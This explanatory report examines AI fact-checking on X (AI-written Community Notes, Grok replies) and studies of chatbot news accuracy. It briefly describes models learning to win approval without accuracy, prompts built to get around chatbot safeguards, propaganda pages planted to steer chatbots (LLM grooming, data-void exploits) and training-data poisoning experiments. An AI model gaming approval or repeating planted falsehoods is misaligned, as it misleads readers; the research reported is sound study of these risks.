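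To give AI and human notes equal exposure, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. They then ran X's scoring software again on the remaining 13,721 ratings, which covered notes on 663 posts. The AI notes scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Both figures are lower than X's own scores because each note had fewer ratings.

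The advantage is real but small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally 71% of the time, the AI note higher 15.8% of the time and the human note higher 13.2% of the time. Among notes written within an hour of each other, X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, not a significant difference. The AI writer's clearest strength was that raters seldom rejected its notes. Li and Bakker couldn't tell which note a person had read first, and learning the facts from one note may have changed how that person judged the next.

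Right-leaning raters preferred the AI notes about half as strongly as left-leaning raters did. The notes' sources may be part of the reason, though the study did not test this. The AI writer cited the news agency Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, while human writers cited it in 1.6% of theirs and linked to posts on X much more often than the AI did.

### Approval and accuracy

The scoring formula doesn't measure truth, so a well-written note that repeats a mistake common to both sides could score as highly as a correct one. Displayed notes seem to be accurate where researchers have checked them, and a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found that 97% were entirely accurate. However, volunteers can cite plenty of good scientific sources on vaccines, while many political claims have no comparable sources.

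Raters' reasons in the field test suggest that style and sourcing explain much of the AI writer's success. Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% against 51%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%). But among raters with complaints, similar shares called the AI notes (24%) and the human notes (23%) incorrect. The AI writer also corrected things that needed no correction, such as jokes and satire. Raters with complaints called 37% of AI notes unnecessary, compared with 26% of human notes.

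Training a model on past ratings of notes teaches it to win approval, which usually accompanies accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Engagement-based ranking uses a similar proxy when it treats a reply as a sign that a post is worth seeing. Approval from both sides is a much better guide than replies, but a capable model may still learn to write notes that sound fair without being accurate.

Some notes also do harm before the rating is finished. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note about protest footage that led people to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation. The footage was genuine, but screenshots of the note spread before enough people had rated it.

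### Whether AI displaces the volunteers

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that people saw no need to write another. It could equally mean that volunteers stopped writing notes because an AI had usually written one first. When the Community Writer and another writer both wrote about a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Displayed notes rose by 86%, so readers have gained on balance so far, whatever the effect on volunteers.

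Some evidence suggests that the Grok chatbot has displaced activity on Community Notes. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared activity after Grok's arrival with a projection of the earlier trend, and that requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below it. Other changes at X could have contributed, and the study concerns people asking a chatbot questions, not AI writing notes.

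Losing volunteers would affect rating most, because X lets only people rate notes. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. Volunteers are slightly more likely to stay after X displays their first note, and AI writers may leave them fewer chances to have one displayed. X could measure AI's effect on volunteers by withholding AI notes from a random set of posts for a month and counting how many notes people write on those posts.

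### Facts that divide the sides

*Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging favours topics people can agree on and may neglect claims that are clearly true or false but contentious. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared.

DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, gives a recent example from the vote count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer posted screenshots of changing vote totals as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt, and Musk helped spread the allegation. The Associated Press, which had published the totals, disputed it, as did California's governor and law enforcement officials. People and AI systems wrote notes, but none gained enough agreement to appear.

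A small number of hostile raters can deliberately cause the same effect. Columbia Journalism Review reports that one note appeared within about three hours, then disappeared a day later after the post's author urged more than 160,000 followers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate it unhelpful. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals on that Telegram channel and one other.

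More AI writing cannot solve this problem, because notes on such subjects are held back by a lack of agreement, not a shortage of writers. X's quota may even make it worse. An AI writer that specialized in elections and had a hit rate of 3% could submit about nine notes a day, while one that stuck to fake animal videos might be allowed the full 500. Many state and local government websites also block automated visitors, which hinders DiResta's own election bot. Even when the bot can get in, the facts may not be published yet. On election day, somebody has to call the polling station, and the officials who know the answer are busy running the vote.

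Readers cannot tell why a post has no note. The post may be accurate, nobody may have checked it, or volunteers may have written a correct note that one side refused to approve.

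## Fact-checks that users request from a chatbot

An X user who doubts a post and finds no Community Note under it can reply "@grok is this true?" and usually gets an answer within about a minute. Volunteers don't have to write or approve the answer, so Grok can respond to far more posts than Community Notes can, but nobody from either political side has vetted what it says.

### From the question to the reply

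Users ask Grok for a fact-check by posting an ordinary public reply to the post they doubt. They rarely specify what they doubt, so Grok has to find the claim in the post. SpaceXAI publishes the bot's standing instructions. According to the website Jiangren, the instructions for one model, Grok 4, list tools for searching the web and X, fetching the rest of a conversation, and viewing images and videos. This description is second-hand, and the bot may not use every tool for every question.

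Grok posts its answer under the question, where anyone can read it. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) found a median delay of 59 seconds in early 2026. When demand is high, X now answers only paying subscribers.

Few other people see these answers. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X opened the bot to its users in March 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80% of requests came inside existing threads, which casual readers seldom open. A displayed Community Note, by contrast, appears directly under the post for everyone.

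Only 17.8% of the requests asked Grok to verify something. Another 36.6% asked for other information, and the rest included jokes, arguments and requests for pictures. Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of users used Grok just once. That figure probably understates repeat use, because a random sample of exchanges will include many regular users only once.

### Who asks, and about whose posts

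Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) set out to collect every English-language fact-checking request to Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots with accounts on X, from February to September 2025. An early version of their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, reported 1,671,841 requests. The newest version, from September 2026, reports 1,555,275 and has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*.

People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. In the early version, supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people have found the same imbalance in accuracy. Supporters of the two parties have therefore begun to choose different chatbots, but so far those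 chatbots have agreed on which side's posts are less accurate.

Most posts that people ask a chatbot about never carry a note. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, which covers all kinds of requests, volunteers wrote a note on 4.9% of the posts. Wack and Warren looked only at fact-check requests from January and February 2026, and found that 15.6% of the posts had at least one note and 3.3% had a displayed one. Of the 968 posts with a displayed note, only 55 had one before somebody first asked Grok, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that first request.

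Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok requests were no more likely to get a helpful note, and they conclude that the two systems run in parallel, with Grok as an early complement. But they compared individual posts, so they could not detect a site-wide fall in volunteering. Indicator reports that Renault and colleagues saw fewer proposed notes after Grok arrived and suspect that chatbots replace notes more than they complement them. They did not show that Grok caused the drop.

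### Doubts about posts that are true

Someone who wrongly dismisses a real evacuation order is as misinformed as someone who believes a fake one. Fact-checking has mostly dealt with people believing false claims. Wack and Warren used questions to Grok to estimate how common it is for people to dismiss true ones. They took a 10% sample of replies that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" and used Claude, an LLM, to classify Grok's answers.

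Of all the posts it answered questions about, Grok judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0% and declined to judge the rest. Among the 19,042 posts that received a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Some people tag Grok to mock the poster, and excluding the questions that Claude classified as insincere raised the share judged true slightly, to 53.2%.

These figures are only as good as Grok's verdicts, so Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge 600 of the cases separately. Where Perplexity reached a clear answer, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity is always right, the true share can be corrected. Counting every question separately, Grok's share of "true" verdicts was 46.9%, which gives:

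corrected share = 0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × (1 − 0.798) = 0.502

The first term is the correct "true" verdicts, and the second is the "false" verdicts on true posts. Grok's errors in the two directions nearly cancel, so the estimate of about half holds even though Grok may often be wrong about a particular post. It would not hold if both models tended to accept the same false claims.

Community Notes cannot help people who doubt a true post. Volunteers can write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but X shows these notes only to other raters. Wack and Warren traced this to a filter in the published code, which removes confirming notes before the software decides which notes to display. Volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts, and none appeared.

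Twitter stopped assigning any status to confirming notes in March 2022, saying that raters often objected that the tweet didn't need a note. The ratings give little support to that reason. In 2021, raters made this objection in 4.2% of their "not helpful" ratings of confirming notes, compared with 17.4% for notes that called a post misleading. X later let raters reject confirming notes again but not approve them for display. It says it plans to change this.

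| | Posts Grok judged true | Posts Grok judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers wrote a note of any kind | 10.4% | 25.7% |
| Volunteers wrote a note confirming the post | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| X displayed a note calling the post misleading | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| X displayed a note confirming the post | 0% | 0% |

The table also shows that volunteers wrote confirming notes slightly more often on posts that Grok judged false, and that raters liked the notes at least as much there. The volunteers may have been defending those posts against critical notes. To display confirming notes safely, X would have to hold them to the same test of agreement across political sides as other notes. Wack and Warren recommend this, along with a check that confirmations don't lend credibility to posts that are accurate but misleading in context.

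Professional fact-checkers neglect true claims. In a collection of more than 115,000 verdicts from 39 organizations, only 8% were "true". The exception is Wisconsin Watch, a newsroom that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, where 73.7% were "true". This matters because people are better at spotting false news than at recognizing true news, according to a review of 67 articles that Wack and Warren cite. They also cite experiments in which warnings about misinformation lowered belief in false claims but made people more sceptical of accurate ones. A chatbot avoids the fact-checkers' bias against true claims because users choose what it checks.

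However, Grok's answers seldom help users check them. Only 30.4% linked to or named a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches and 9.8% gave only a verdict. Dan Williams's argument that chatbots improve on human experts depends partly on people being able to ask for the evidence, which Grok's users can still do by asking a second question.

### Breaking news

Grok is least reliable just after an event, when many people want to know what is real. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined about 130,000 posts that Grok published from 12 to 15 June 2025 about the conflict. Nearly half dealt with misinformation and verification.

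One AI-generated video, which supposedly showed the ruins of Tel Aviv's main airport, reached 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 answers. Grok confirmed the damage to one person and denied it to another, sometimes within the same minute. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and cited text that wasn't in the video. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the answers said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Grok began citing the note within a minute of the first known sighting of it, and its accuracy improved, though a few answers still called the footage real.

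Such inconsistency is a particular problem for the hope that AI can restore shared facts. People who asked the same chatbot about the same video got opposite answers, and this did not require any information about their politics.

Web search doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When another fake video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok called it authentic and pointed to reports by CBS News, CNN and others. Those outlets had accurately reported that missiles hit the city, but their reports didn't show that the video was real. Grok did better with a viral claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said it could not verify the claim.

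Similar failures continued into 2026. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists confident errors by Grok about US strikes in Iran, Alex Pretti's killing and the attack at Bondi Beach. Mantzarlis advises against relying on Grok for any single fast-moving story, but thinks its answers may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts.

The accuracy of these fact-checks often depends on whether a person has already checked the claim. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) tracks how often Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, around the start of a larger war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Factnameh published 92 checks and investigations in the 40 days before the ceasefire. Grok's replies mentioned it three times on the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second. The total reached 560 by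 8 April, in 17 languages. Many of the replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, because people wrongly claimed that real footage of it came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. ASL19 counted mentions rather than correct answers, and it has an interest in the result because it publishes Factnameh.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact saw the same dependence when it tested several chatbots in 2026. Grok and one Gemini model correctly debunked two sets of claims by referring to Full Fact's articles after they were published. OpenAI objected that the charity had tested its models through the developer interface, not ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves.

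Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls a curated collection of evidence the most promising aid for automated checking. Somebody has to produce that evidence and keep it current, which is demanding. Chatbots can carry fact-checkers' work to many more people, but they will have less to find if fact-checking organizations close. Some are already hard for chatbots to find. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked the software that AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

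### How the answers change readers' beliefs

An early experiment suggested that AI fact-checks could make readers' judgment worse. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some people saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or by human fact-checkers. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed.

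Human fact-checks raised discernment between true and false headlines by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance. ChatGPT had correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It labelled 4 true headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other 13, often because it had no information on the event.

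These mistakes misled readers. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Averaged over all 20 headlines of each type, these shifts are about 2.6 and 0.9 points, which together account for most of the 4.5-point loss. People may have read "unsure" as a sign that a claim was plausible.

Participants in the experiment were told when a check came from ChatGPT, but not that the other checks came from people, so distrust of AI could explain part of the difference. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) report three experiments with 3,978 people in which fact-checks still helped readers separate true from false claims when they knew that AI was involved. This makes bad verdicts a more likely cause than distrust,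 and newer models can search for recent events that ChatGPT 3.5 had no information about.

Renault and colleagues found better results in a later survey experiment, in which they showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. However, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

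The split depended on people knowing the chatbot's name, so the content of the checks cannot fully explain it. Grok's reputation probably matters. Musk, a prominent political figure, owns it and has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, whereas few people associate Perplexity with a party. Readers who have no time to examine the evidence can decide how much to trust Grok's verdict based on what they think of Musk. If so, a chatbot could become more accurate without winning over people who dislike its owner.

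People sometimes accept corrections from politically slanted sources. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent LLMs* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT 5.1, an OpenAI model. One searched only left-leaning outlets and followed instructions to express left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again.

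Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics clashed with the participant's. The clash reduced the gain in trust only when the chatbot confirmed a true headline that was also far from the participant's politics. Party may have mattered less than it did with Grok because these chatbots had no famous owner and participants had to exchange at least one message with them. Rating the headlines both before and after may also have given participants a hint of what the researchers expected.

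But He and colleagues confirmed the most worrying finding of the early experiment, that wrong and inconclusive answers changed people's trust too. The newer models do more good mainly because they are right more often. Readers have not become better at noticing when a chatbot is wrong.

### Agreement with fact-checkers as a measure of accuracy

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a chatbot's verdicts by comparing them with those of professional fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report that in the newest version of Renault and colleagues' study, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3, a model from early 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

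The early version covered only 100 posts, and its results were less favourable to the bots. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can use directly did better than the bot on X. With samples of this size, a gap of one or two points is very weak evidence that one bot is better than another.

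An agreement rate of 57.9% does not mean that Grok was wrong about the other 42.1%, because the fact-checkers cannot all have been right when they disagreed. Suppose that each fact-checker picks the correct label 75% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the two wrong labels. Two of them would then agree on:

0.75 × 0.75 + 2 × (0.125 × 0.125) = 59.4% of posts

That is almost exactly the observed rate. Under the same assumptions, a chatbot that agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time would be right about 73% of the time.

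The 73% figure depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent, which may be false. A chatbot that copied one fact-checker's verdicts would always match that person but be right only 75% of the time. Grok often draws on published fact-checks and news reports, so it may repeat professionals' errors. The fact-checkers may also have disagreed more about labels than about facts, for instance over whether to label a true statement with a missing detail "true" or "uncertain".

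A chatbot that matches the professionals therefore agrees with them about as closely as they agree with each other. This supports Williams's claim that chatbots spread expert opinion, but it doesn't establish that the opinion is correct. An average over many posts also doesn't show how well a chatbot will do in the first hours of a war.

For similar reasons, a chatbot that disagrees with a Community Note is not necessarily wrong. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites the finding by Renault and colleagues that the two chatbots rated as true 21 to 28% of the posts that notes called misleading. Some of these verdicts were surely errors. But Wack and Warren examined 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37.4% did not dispute the main claim. Those notes objected to its framing, added context, corrected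 a detail or pointed out that it was out of date. A post can be both true and misleading, which a one-word verdict cannot express.

Comparing chatbots with each other takes less work but is less informative. The 52.6% agreement between Grok and Perplexity that Noah Smith cites comes from the early version of Renault and colleagues' study. It is far lower than the 80 to 84% in Wack and Warren's check, mainly because Wack and Warren left out unclear verdicts. Grok and Perplexity agreed on at most 79% of the posts where both gave a definite verdict, which is close to Wack and Warren's result.

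Even when chatbots fully agree, they can be wrong. During the June 2025 war, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. On X, both Grok and Perplexity told users it was true.

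## How accurately chatbots explain the news

People also ask chatbots to explain whole news stories, and may read nothing else on the subject. An explanation leaves more room for error than a reply about one doubtful post, because it contains many claims and depends on which sources the chatbot selects.

### Who uses chatbots for news

The share of people who use a chatbot for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% call chatbots their main source. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Weekly use was 14% in South Korea, 4% in the UK and 6% in the United States, where it did not grow, according to Press Gazette's report on the same survey.

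Use is highest among the youngest group (17%, against 5% of the oldest) and among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), who also tend to follow the news more closely. The high use at the political extremes fits the argument that chatbots moderate opinion, because people there have the furthest to move.

Worldwide, only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among everyone else. Good experiences may build trust, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to try them. The most common use is asking follow-up questions, which 42% of users do, and 33% ask how reliable a news source is.

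Far more people see AI answers without seeking them out. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach 2.5 billion users a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026 (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions, and only 7.5% of searches about politics. Google says it holds overviews back on sensitive and fast-changing topics, but it doesn't publish the criteria.

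### From a question to an answer with sources

A chatbot with web search answers a news question in roughly four steps, and each can introduce errors:

1. Deciding whether to search. If the model answers from its training alone, it may describe a situation that has since changed.
2. Selecting pages. The model writes search queries and picks pages from the results. It may miss the right page or settle on one about a similar event. Some news sites block AI companies' software, so their reports may never come up.
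3. Writing the answer. The model condenses what it found. It can misread a page, attach a quotation to the wrong person or drop a word such as "proposed".
4. Attaching sources. The model links its statements to pages, but the linked page may not contain the statement.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured errors in the first three steps. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories in six languages. They put all 2,100 questions to six models with web search. When they repeated the questions about the US and Canada with search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing at random among the five options would score 20%.

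Three LLMs then classified the 1,497 errors that the models had made with search on.

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The model found no page, or no adequate page, on the subject | 38.8% |
| It used a page on the same subject that gave different details | 32.7% |
| It had the right information but gave an answer that the software couldn't score | 9.2% |
| It overrode the page with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
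| It misread the page, mixed up dates or dropped a qualifier | 6.6% |
| It attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 4.5% |

Selecting the wrong pages caused over 70% of the errors, and models that reached the right page usually read it correctly. The 70% figure is approximate, because all three LLMs agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

All six models scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79% against 89 to 91% in the other languages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models gave the 10 to 12% found on English-language shipping sites. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a reader in India would get.

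Different chatbots also rely on different news sources. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC forbids AI companies from collecting its pages without permission, so a low figure may only mean that the company follows this rule.

Xu and colleagues examined the fourth step by splitting 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and comparing each claim with the pages cited. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4%. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers couldn't read posts on social media. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. In overviews on politics, the cited pages supported 93.7% of claims, which was better than average. These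 rates don't measure accuracy, since an unsupported claim may be true and a cited page may be wrong.

### How often the answers are right

In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right option 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. Developers have since released newer models.

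These scores support the idea that chatbots give people the same facts. If one model is right on 95.6% of questions and another on 95.0%, both must be right, and so agree, on at least 90.6%. By comparison, Grok and Perplexity gave matching verdicts on about half of the disputed posts on X. The BBC questions mostly asked for plain details that partisans have little reason to dispute, such as the city that hosted a round of peace talks.

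The scores are also a best case. In a one-day check without answer options, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. Accuracy fell much further when Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to the question. For example, a BBC story described the nine people killed in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the altered question asked who the six survivors were and included the description of the dead as an option. On 100 such questions, Grok 4 scored 70%, Claude 46% and GPT-5 19%, although each had scored at least 88% on unaltered questions. GPT-5 detected the false detail only 36% of the time. Claude detected it 78% of the time but often still picked a wrong option. Real users also misremember details, though their errors are probably less neat than the ones in these questions.

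### Why other tests give worse results, or better ones

The best-known warning about chatbots and news came from public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 organizations in 18 countries judge how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Answers had improved since an earlier BBC study. The broadcasters have a stake in the subject because chatbots compete with them for audiences.

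The 45% doesn't contradict the 90% scores on BBC questions. More of the answers had sourcing problems than inaccuracies, and a multiple-choice test ignores sourcing. The journalists also judged whole answers, in which a single mistake is enough to count. The typical AI Overview makes 12 claims. If each claim in a 12-claim answer had a 2% chance of being seriously wrong, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one such error would be:

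1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5%

That is close to the 20% the journalists found. A chatbot can therefore get 98% of individual facts right and still mislead readers on some point in about one in five answers.

Propaganda is a harder test because somebody has deliberately published false accounts that the chatbot may find. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR. NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One of them, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", referred to a site in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

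The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed 18 of 120 times, or 15%. NPR counted a page of results as a failure only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information. That standard was lenient, since a page that passed could still include links to false information. AI summaries above the search results did worse than the ordinary links, though they debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the responses classed as failures still had useful context and links.

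NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time on average. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that the audits use three kinds of prompt: neutral ones, leading ones that assume the claim is true, and malicious ones that try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The malicious prompts show how easily a propagandist could use a chatbot, but they show little about what it would tell a curious reader. The average also includes weaker chatbots. In August 2025, Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims 57% of the time, while Claude did so 10% of the time.

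| Test | What the chatbots answered | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Multiple-choice questions on same-day BBC stories | A wrong option | 4–31% |
| The same, with a false detail added | Questions that misstate the story | A wrong option | 30–81% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Open questions about the news | Any significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% |
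| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Questions built on foreign propaganda | Not challenging the false story | 7% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Prompts about false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |

Chatbots can also look more accurate than they are when they refuse to answer questions. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots gave false information 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Chatbots therefore answered only 69% of questions in 2024, and 26% of those answers contained false information (18 ÷ 69). Unless the refused questions were unusually hard, about half of the rise came from answering more questions.

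### What curated evidence adds

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) set a stricter task in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated, and asked the models to rate them on the same six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". For each rating, they combined how often the model agreed with PolitiFact when it chose that rating with the share of PolitiFact's claims with that rating that the model identified. They then averaged the six results into a score from 0 to 1.

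Without search, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason before answering did little better. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but it didn't help Google's models, which almost never cited a source. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, scores rose by an average of 233%, and the highest was 0.90.

The low scores make the models look worse at judging truth than they were, because confusing "Mostly true" with "Half true" counted as a full error. The high scores exaggerate the benefit of good evidence, since a model could do very well by copying. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the software included the matching summary among the six it supplied 98% of the time. The experiment shows that models can find and use an existing fact-check, but it doesn't test whether they could reach the same verdict from the underlying evidence.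 The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and most of the claims were old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current chatbots handle fresh news.

GPT models with search cited mostly credible sources, but these sources leaned left overall, even excluding PolitiFact. Conservatives who check the links may therefore distrust a correct answer.

### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

Propagandists can try to influence chatbots' answers through LLM grooming, which means publishing large numbers of web pages so that chatbots will absorb or cite them. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites publish nothing original and only repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.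 Pulse-Z reports that their output rose from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suspected that the sites were meant for chatbots rather than human readers.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers, and seven cited Pravda articles directly, according to the AI Incident Database. When asked why President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten repeated the story as fact. Zelensky had not banned the app, which had never been available in Ukraine.

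Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this explanation. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Nearly all the references to Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is a "data void", a subject with so few reliable pages that searches return unreliable ones.

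The Truth Social story fits this account. When asked about it for the UTS article in late 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot called it false and linked to fact-checks. By then search engines could find NewsGuard's report and other debunkings, though the chatbots may also have improved. Abu-Fadel cites a larger comparison by Morgan Wack and other researchers, in which models rejected 93% of the false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. The fact-checkers may have picked stories that were easier to refute, so their work may not explain the whole gap.

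Propagandists can exploit a data void by publishing pages on a subject that nobody else covers. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found that 73% of 149 chatbot answers that cited or used attacker-controlled pages gave no warning about the source. The number of pages matters little in this kind of attack. One page in a data void may influence a chatbot's answers more than thousands of propaganda articles about the war in Ukraine, where the chatbot can find plenty of good reporting.

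Grooming in the stricter sense, through training data, is harder to detect. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a game that depended on the same facts, however, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. False training text can therefore change what a model says, but the experiment doesn't show that the Pravda network has done this to any popular chatbot, whose training data is vastly larger. As a precaution, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the network's sites from its training data.

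### What AI answers do to publishers

AI answers reduce the income that pays the reporters who fill data voids. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Another study estimated that English Wikipedia articles lost about 15% of their traffic. Premium publishers surveyed in mid-2025 reported a median drop of 10% in visits from Google compared with the year before. The travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic.

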